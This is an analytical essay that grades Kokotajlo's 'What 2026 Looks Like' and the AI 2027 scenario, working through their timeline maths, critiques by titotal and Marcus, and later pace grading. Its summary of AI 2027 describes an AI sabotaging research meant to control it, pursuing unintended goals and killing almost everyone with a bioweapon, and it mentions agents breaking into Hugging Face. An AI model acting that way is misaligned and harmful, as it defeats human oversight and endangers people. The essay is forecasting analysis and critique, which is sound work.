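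### The grades for 2022 to 2024

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covered the scenario's first three chapters. Its author, a LessWrong user, listed 33 statements that could reasonably count as meaningful predictions, and an AI model given the same text found two more. The author graded each prediction 2 if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
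|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The published table gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its rows add up to 9 and 7. The row counts give a score of 67%, with half credit for partly right, and an average grade of 1.34 rather than the published 1.43.

The State of AI Report's one-year predictions scored lower, at 57% with half credit, but they had to meet stricter rules on wording. Kokotajlo wasn't writing a list of predictions, so phrases such as "The hype is building" had to be turned into claims for the evaluation. The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, commented on a first version, and his comments led to changes in several grades. Lifland did not check every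 claim or endorse every score.

The evaluation also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. It rated three claims as the most impressive: that revenue would cover training costs in 2023, that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The evidence for the last claim was originally a model trained with about a fourteenth of that amount. The author replaced it with Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, after a reader suggested it. Grok-2 is a much better match, but the claim should be checked against the largest run of 2024, whichever model that was.

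Other judges disagreed with some of the grades. Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and he accepted this. The essay is inconsistent on this point. Its biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and aren't much bigger in 2024, but they have "trillions" by 2025. The evaluation listed the claim that hype would fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but one of its readers thought the claim was exactly right. Because there are so few claims, a handful of disputes like these could change the score by ten points.

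### The grades for 2025 and 2026

Collier's interview with Kokotajlo, published in the magazine Asterisk, also covered the later chapters. The grades below are based on that interview and on events up to early October 2026.

| Chapter | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Partly right | It happened in 2022, with a caveat discussed below |
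| 2025 | Developers focus on making models run longer, in systems with many parts | Right | Step-by-step reasoning and teams of AI agents became common |
| 2025 | Tests that tempt AIs into treachery give confusing results | Right | Researchers ran many such tests and argued about what they meant |
| 2025 | AI writes most of at least one popular LessWrong post | Wrong | Neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could recall one |
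| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right | At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right | The figure was too low, if anything: Kokotajlo says billions now do |
| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | Wrong | Processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little revenue |
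| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins | Partly right | There is a shortage, but the old one never ended |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their feelings and an unjust system | Partly right | Some companies dropped flat denials, but chatbots have no such shared story |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four ideological territories | Wrong | Left and right still share large platforms such as X |

Of the ten claims, four were right, three partly right and three wrong. Counting the partly right claims as half gives a score of 55%, about the same as for 2024. The ten claims came up in the interview, and a different selection from the two chapters could give a different result.

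The essay's best claim is probably the one about running models longer. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be once models could predict text well. His answer was to train them to produce text, then let them use long notes to work towards better answers, then have several of them check and call on each other. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the years right.

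### What the essay got wrong

The essay's largest error was about propaganda, which takes up much of the 2024 and 2026 chapters. Kokotajlo now says he was "probably just wrong about this overall", though he is unsure. In the essay, campaigns measure how each piece of content changes people's opinions and train models on the results. He used to attribute the error to governments, companies and parties being slower to misuse the technology than he had feared. In the interview he gave another explanation, saying that many technology companies in 2021 seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and that he had assumed they would continue with better tools until the right built its own internet. Instead the practice became less common, and some companies moved towards Donald Trump, who won the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins in the essay.

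Collier suggested two further reasons: people rarely change their core political beliefs, and developers have found it hard to give a model a partisan slant because models pick up similar views from their training data wherever they are built. Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would aim for a tilt too slight for outsiders to notice, and that the effect might be as big as he had predicted. That is possible, but the forecast could never be proved wrong if unseen effects counted in its favour. The visible change he predicted, the division of the internet into separate territories, did not happen.

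Two events came earlier than in the story. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the essay doesn't mention export controls until its section on 2024. Astral Codex Ten counts this as an error of almost two years. Read literally, though, the essay's sentence means only that a chip battle is under way in 2024, which was true. The essay also presents expert play in the game Diplomacy as a new milestone of 2025, but Meta's system Cicero reached it in late 2022.

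Kokotajlo points out that Cicero's human opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembers it, the developers feared that people who knew would talk Cicero into giving up its resources. Meta also built Cicero from many small, specialised models, while the system in the essay had one giant general model at its centre. This difference matters more than the date, because in the story developers learn to build assistants through Diplomacy. They actually trained agents on mathematics, programming and web research. The essay was therefore right about the kind of AI that would arrive in 2025 and 2026 but wrong about how developers would learn to build it.

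The scenario was too optimistic about how quickly chip factories would be built. The evaluation counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said this was a myth, and that he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. His example concerns the use of AI rather than construction, and one bad forecast about factories is too little evidence to settle her question.

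### Whether the errors grow with distance

The share of fully correct claims falls from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023, 44% for 2024 and 40% for the ten later claims. One would expect this decline if each year builds on the guesses of the year before, but the numbers are small. If the 14 correct claims for 2022 and 2024 were distributed at random among the 25 claims for those two years, the 2022 chapter would still contain seven or more of them about one time in nine.

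The early chapters are mostly about models and companies, while the 2024 and 2026 chapters have long passages on politics and society. The evaluator had the impression that the technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society, so some of the decline in accuracy may come from the change of subject rather than from forecasting further ahead. The technical errors went in both directions. Kokotajlo admitted he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were, but the evaluator judged his claims about capabilities too cautious overall.

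### From this success to later forecasts

"He got it all right," Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten, and then listed exceptions. The post announced *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had helped to write, so his praise may be sincere but isn't an independent assessment.

A more general problem is that forecasts become famous after they succeed. If 50 people each write a scenario that has a 2% chance of matching events closely, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. People then read, grade and quote the one that matched and forget the rest. Kokotajlo's essay came from a project in which several people wrote scenarios. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two small workshops and says the project had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection of stories. Nobody has graded the whole collection.

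The problem is real but limited here. Two newsletters linked to the essay within a month of its publication, so it had readers long before its success was known. Few other scenarios were as detailed, and Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a more accurate one that they had written in 2021. Still, the essay's reputation has clearly grown with its success. He now calls it his most popular blog post, as he and his colleagues mention in introducing *AI 2027*. His link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), received 38 points and one comment, which particularly praised the discussion of propaganda.

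The 35 claims are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on each other and the grades partly count one good judgement several times. If language models kept improving and companies sold them as chatbots, as Kokotajlo assumed, then the hype, the start-ups and the revenue were much more likely to follow.

People disagree about whether that judgement was unusual in 2021. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, found the essay surprisingly prescient but wondered whether the best-informed people at the time would have found it a little boring. Kokotajlo replied that the story had seemed less wild to insiders, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. But it is easier to agree with a forecast after reading it than to write one, and Kokotajlo was relying on his own memory of friendly feedback.

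Professional forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. In a contest that opened the same month as the essay, they predicted that by June 2022 the best AI would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the result was 50.3%. They also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the result was about 68%. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created the contest, reported the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). He had thought the MATH forecasts were too high, and argued that the typical machine learning researcher would probably have been further off. Kokotajlo's essay gives no benchmark scores, so it can't be compared directly with these forecasts, but rapid progress was clearly not the consensus expectation.

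Thane also asked whether Kokotajlo was unusually good at prediction or had made simple extrapolations about something few people were watching. Kokotajlo answered that making such extrapolations is the best way to be good at prediction. If he is right, his advantage should have shrunk, since far more people now watch AI closely.

The years of the essay that have been checked don't cover the part of Kokotajlo's view that matters most to *AI 2027*, which is whether automated research will make progress explode. His 2021 forecast on that question is in the 2027 chapter, which he never published. The checked years describe fairly steady progress, which is compatible both with a takeover in 2027 and with decades of ordinary growth. Kokotajlo told Collier that the essay had covered the steps from predicting text to generating it, then to step-by-step reasoning, then to agents. *AI 2027* has to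 get more steps right, including new kinds of AI architecture and an explosion in the speed of AI research. Asked how much the essay's success should raise people's trust in him, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". That success is good evidence that he understood where language models were going.

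## AI 2027: the scenario and the calculations behind its dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors released on April 3, 2025, covers in detail the year that his 2021 scenario left out. Supplements on the website explain the authors' reasoning about computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, and timing. The timelines supplement forecasts when AI will take over programming at the leading AI company, and the takeoff supplement forecasts how quickly superintelligence would follow.

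### The story and its milestones

In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. These agents bungle many tasks and struggle to attract users. Agents that specialise in coding and research are starting to change those professions, although the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. From late 2025 the story follows OpenBrain, a company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind.

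The table lists the main milestones, several of which come from AXRP's interview with Lifland, *50* (2026), and from cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's summary in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*.

| Date in the story | Milestone | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable personal assistants, useful coding agents | Research agents search the internet for half an hour per question |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is very good at helping with AI research | Its training takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4's |
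| Early 2026 | AI clearly speeds up AI research | Software progress is 1.5 times as fast as with humans alone |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 never stops learning | Three huge data centres produce training data and two update the model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | By definition, 30 AI coders per human engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best human |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people |
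| Around the start of 2028 | Agent-5 is superintelligent | This comes about a year after the automation of coding |

In early 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) of OpenBrain's best model, and from then on is only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. One employee quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each outcome.

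In the "race" ending, the committee lets work on the AI continue. The AI builds successors that share its goals, and in 2028 robots start building more robots. The US and China agree to run their AIs on new chips that supposedly keep the AIs to agreed goals, but neither country's AI has the goals its developers intended. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, although nobody has time to verify that it does.

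The authors are more confident in some parts of the story than in others. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group starts its role-playing exercises about AI development in April 2027, just after the theft and the first superhuman coder, because this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments may start to consider extreme measures, and the exercises have ended in many different ways.

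### How the authors chose the dates

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median for advanced AI was then 2027. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly needed to train it on those. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was still the year they considered most likely, but their medians were later.

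The timelines calculation came too late to determine the dates in the story, which were hard to change by then. Lifland told AXRP that the team had finished the computing forecasts early and put them straight into the text. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but he said that the takeoff and timelines forecasts otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. An error in the timelines calculation therefore weakens the case for 2027 but doesn't show that the authors chose the year because of it.

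Lifland also described a problem with always choosing the most likely next event. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely course every month will always leave it out. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. The authors tried to avoid a story that was too normal, and Lifland thinks they should have included more surprises. They also chose some details they considered unlikely. He remembers giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AI ends up with, because any specific guess would probably be wrong.

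AI 2027 also has a slowdown ending, partly to show what success might look like and partly to avoid seeming certain of disaster. Its writers tried for a while to draft an ending in which humanity had much longer to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the politics realistic.

### Counting the doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 agents for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing budget. The agents needn't be good at choosing which experiments to run. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption.

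Their simpler method needs a starting point, a speed and a finishing line:

- **The starting point** was an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **The speed** was one doubling every 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but only 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and they chose a figure in between.
- **The finishing line** was the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but set a much higher bar for METR's.

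A working year is 2,000 hours, so Jurkovic's 1.5 months are 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Lifland's ten years are 80,000 times the starting horizon, or about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025, and Lifland's in April 2031, after 73 months. Both dates are well after the scenario's date of March 2027.

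### When each doubling is faster than the last

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be "superexponential", meaning faster than exponential. In these cases they made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

*S* = *T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹).

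Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original equation cancels everything on the right except the first term and the new last one. That leaves 0.1*S* = *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so

*S* = *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

With a first doubling of four months, ten doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or about 26 months, instead of 40. The difference grows with the number of doublings:

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 4 months each | Months if each takes 10% less time |
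|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours, about 1.5 working months | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | About 131 working years | 80 | 35.1 |
| 40 | About 137 million working years | 160 | 39.4 |

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches *T*/0.1, which is 40 months here. AI would pass every finite horizon before then, and the formula gives no meaningful answer after that.

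With AI 2027's figure of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, around the end of 2028. AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months, in August 2027, and Lifland's after 37 months, in April 2028. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which would shift the date by more than two years if doublings came at a constant pace, but shifts it by less than eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. The assumption that doublings shrink therefore affects the date more than the choice of threshold does.

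Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up its own development along the way, even in the runs with a constant doubling time. They repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and Lifland's median was August 2027.

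### From passing a benchmark to doing the job

Lifland put more weight on another method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that also appeared in AI Digest's survey. He and Jurkovic considered that score roughly equal to the best human's. The problems are short, self-contained and scored automatically, so an AI that reached this score would still fall short of real engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates.

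| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
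| Sum of the median estimates | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The individual ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for working from vague instructions, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. He found it intuitive that AI able to handle long projects would soon handle vague ones too, but noted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly affected real work less than he expected.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more basic objection that people are bad at listing what a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The row for unforeseen gaps is meant to cover this, but its value is a guess. A reply argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, but granted that people once thought mastering chess would require general intelligence.

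The methods gave these median dates for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| After allowing for outside factors | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

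According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year to their forecasts because governments might intervene, leading companies might have setbacks, and those companies might not make automated coding their top priority. All three final medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder are later than the scenario's date, and this is the earliest of the scenario's major breakthroughs in 2027.

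### How faster research shortens the next steps

A company with a superhuman coder could do at least 900 times as much coding as its human engineers, because it would have 30 times as many AI coders as engineers, each working 30 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a much smaller effect on research. Their median estimates were that algorithms would improve 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) as fast as without AI. Someone still has to choose the experiments, and running them takes computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase.

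They also assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and additional computing power for the other half. If only the algorithmic half speeds up, by Lifland's factor of 8.5, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast.

The takeoff calculation estimates how long it would take to get from one milestone to the next if only humans did the research, then divides that time by the speed-up from AI. The result depends on whether the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty. The next table is a simplified example with invented numbers. Research starts eight times as fast as with humans alone, and each step needs twice as much work as the one before. The last three columns give the time each step takes.

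| Step | With human researchers only | Speed-up quadruples after each step | Speed-up doubles | Speed-up stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 2 years | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Superhuman researcher to a far better one | 4 years | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Far better researcher to superintelligence | 8 years | 0.75 months | 3 months | 12 months |
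| Total | 14 years | 5.25 months | 9 months | 21 months |

If the speed-up quadruples with each step, each step takes half as long as the last and the total cannot exceed six months, for the same reason that the shrinking doublings have a limit. If the speed-up stays at eight, research is still much faster than today, but each step takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. In *AI 2027*, getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher takes about half a year, and reaching superintelligence takes about as long again. The scenario therefore depends on the speed-up continuing to grow at least as quickly as the problems get harder.

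Nobody could measure any of this in 2025. Lifland's 80% interval for the first speed-up ran from 2.5 to 40 times. In the example, changing only this speed-up from the low end to the high end would shorten the first step from almost ten months to 18 days.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), was published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. He examined the code as well as the text, and mainly objected to the shrinking doublings because their limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

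He also found the evidence for this curve thin. The 10% was a fixed number with no range around it. METR's recent data did show faster growth, but that could have been a temporary jump or a new constant speed. To show how little the data settled, he drew six curves that could each be defended as fitting METR's measurements if one accepted a plausible reason to discount some of them:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
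|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of them. Most predicted superhuman coders within ten years, but he pointed out that they did so because they shared assumptions, including that METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress towards automating AI research.

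Some of his criticisms concerned errors and poor explanations. A graph the authors had promoted as their prediction didn't come from the model. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while Jurkovic estimated the effect on algorithms at 3–30%.

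The backward test revealed a programming error. The code overestimated how much AI would speed up its own development in the years before it became a superhuman coder. The speed-up was supposed to rise slowly at first. Halfway through its rise from 1.1 to 8.5, it should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06.

The authors paid titotal $500 and published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December 2025. Fixing the error made Lifland's median in the time-horizon method nine months later. He had already moved it 18 months later in May, mostly to account better for diminishing returns to research after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Together the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The reply described such a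 revision as normal in a young field and praised titotal's section with the six curves, saying it would have suited their own blog.

They kept the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the last, and Lifland now thinks he should have given it a probability above 45%. He argues that AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which it could never reach by doubling at regular intervals. He also argues that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so AI that can manage a project of 1,000 years might need little extra skill for one of 2,000, while going from one minute to two may require new knowledge.

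These are reasonable arguments that the doublings will eventually get faster, if AI ever becomes that capable. They don't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate, and the early dates depend on both. titotal was also unconvinced by the idea of an infinite horizon, which, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time.

The two sides also disagree about how people should use such an uncertain model. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on it. Lifland answered that people can't avoid making such decisions. Someone who goes to law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless within a few years, even if they never estimate the probability. *The practical value of flawed models*, by an outside reader, praised the technical critique but thought titotal too confident about how people should use models. A 30% chance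 of superhuman coders by 2027 is still high enough to justify preparing for them. But the correction lowered the chance from above 50%, so nobody should have made plans that depended on the original figure.

### Marcus and the charge of fiction

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", although he shared its authors' worry that the world is unprepared. He objected on technical grounds that *AI 2027* makes each new agent much better than the last without really explaining how OpenBrain built it. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies produce. This works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but Marcus pointed out that nobody knows how to check invented data about a drone war or the effects of a tariff. He also expected agents like Agent-1 to remain demonstrations "for years". Coding agents moved beyond demonstrations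 much sooner, but programming answers are easy to check, so their success doesn't refute his point about other areas.

He then estimated the probability of the darker ending. He assumed that it required eight independent steps, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. If each step had an 80% chance, it would be 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since AI that automates research would make several of the later ones more likely. And even if the complete story, with all its details through 2035, is very unlikely, superhuman AI by 2027 could still be much more likely.

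Marcus made a stronger argument about the effect on readers. He mentioned the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a woman called Linda and found that people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail makes the description more convincing. *AI 2027* has a lot of such detail, and the wide ranges are in a supplement that Marcus called thoughtful but hidden.

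Later events support him. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the change as the official delay of a prediction and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note near the top of its page explaining that its authors' medians had always been later than 2027, a note it could have included in April.

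*AI 2027* defends telling a single detailed story on the grounds that vague claims are hard to argue with. Readers could earn $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Alexander hoped that people would find it "totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He thought the forecast was far off and was looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions first.

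## AI 2027 compared with events up to late 2026

In February 2026, ten months after *AI 2027* appeared, its authors published their first grading of it and judged that events were moving at about two thirds of the story's speed. In November they announced that AI had begun to speed up its own development, five months earlier than in the story. That claim depends on a single investigation at Anthropic, and critics dispute how to interpret it.

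### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed a scenario predicted, so 1 means that events are on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third.

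AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 numerical predictions of this kind:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon, against the authors' model | A curve that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly above the curve | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph they published | A steeper curve, drawn in error | Below the curve | 0.66 |
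| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Highest valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Far behind |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it started | Behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth and a much larger training run | Growth as predicted, but probably no run larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

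The time-horizon multiplier of 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, because readers saw the graph. The multiplier of 1.04 is more useful for judging whether the underlying calculation was sound.

Research speed-up scored low mostly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. It did so partly because of a trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial by METR (2026), programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. The intervals around both estimates included zero. METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a trial that sometimes forbade it.

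The group's overall figure depends on how it averages. It first averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where progress stayed close to the predicted pace. Suppose all seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, had 0.5. The direct average would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 0.73, but the average of the five categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 0.6. The group preferred the lower figure because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what that power will achieve. This reason is sensible, but the group also chose the categories.

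The group raised its estimate to about 75% in a July note and to 70–90% in August. It converts a multiplier into dates by dividing the time that events take in the scenario by the multiplier. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication.

| Multiplier | Months to the start of takeoff | Date | Months to the end | Date |
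|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | January 2027 | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 | 25.0 | May 2027 | 38.1 | June 2028 |
| 0.75 | 28.0 | August 2027 | 42.7 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 | 32.3 | December 2027 | 49.2 | May 2029 |
| 0.58 | 36.2 | April 2028 | 55.2 | November 2029 |

Dividing by 0.65 gives the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years. The division also assumes that the same multiplier applies to the whole story. The authors measured it over nine fairly ordinary months, but most of 2027 in the story depends on AI doing the research, which those months could hardly test.

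### Predictions without numbers

The authors judged most of their other predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, and the launch post for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip. Few people adopted such agents, while coding agents spread much faster. As in the story, the agents were impressive but unreliable, though the authors think coding agents may have been a bit more reliable than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official ratings of how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

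AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about the gap between companies. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the group put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. A reader commented that the group hadn't named the leading company, and doubted that there was one. OpenBrain's lead matters to the plot because the "slowdown" ending relies on the company having a few months to spare.

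Other predictions are harder to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would no longer happen in ordinary use. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, and a footnote in the scenario excludes provoked incidents. In February the group was also unsure how well AI could hack without human help. Much of that doubt was removed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) confirms the break-in.

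Some of the accurate passages in AI 2027 deserve little credit as forecasts. For example, companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario was published in April 2025, and the group said so.

### METR's time horizons

*AI 2027*'s authors consider METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. In the table below, the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two come from METR's later measurements.

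| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

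METR built its original measure from three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a second to machine learning problems that take experts eight hours (Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). A model's horizon is uncertain if few tasks are near that length. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that it attributed to a lack of data. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models' (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Joel Becker of METR said of the Opus 4.6 result that the team was "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there" (Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). METR now calls anything above 16 hours unreliable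 with its current tasks.

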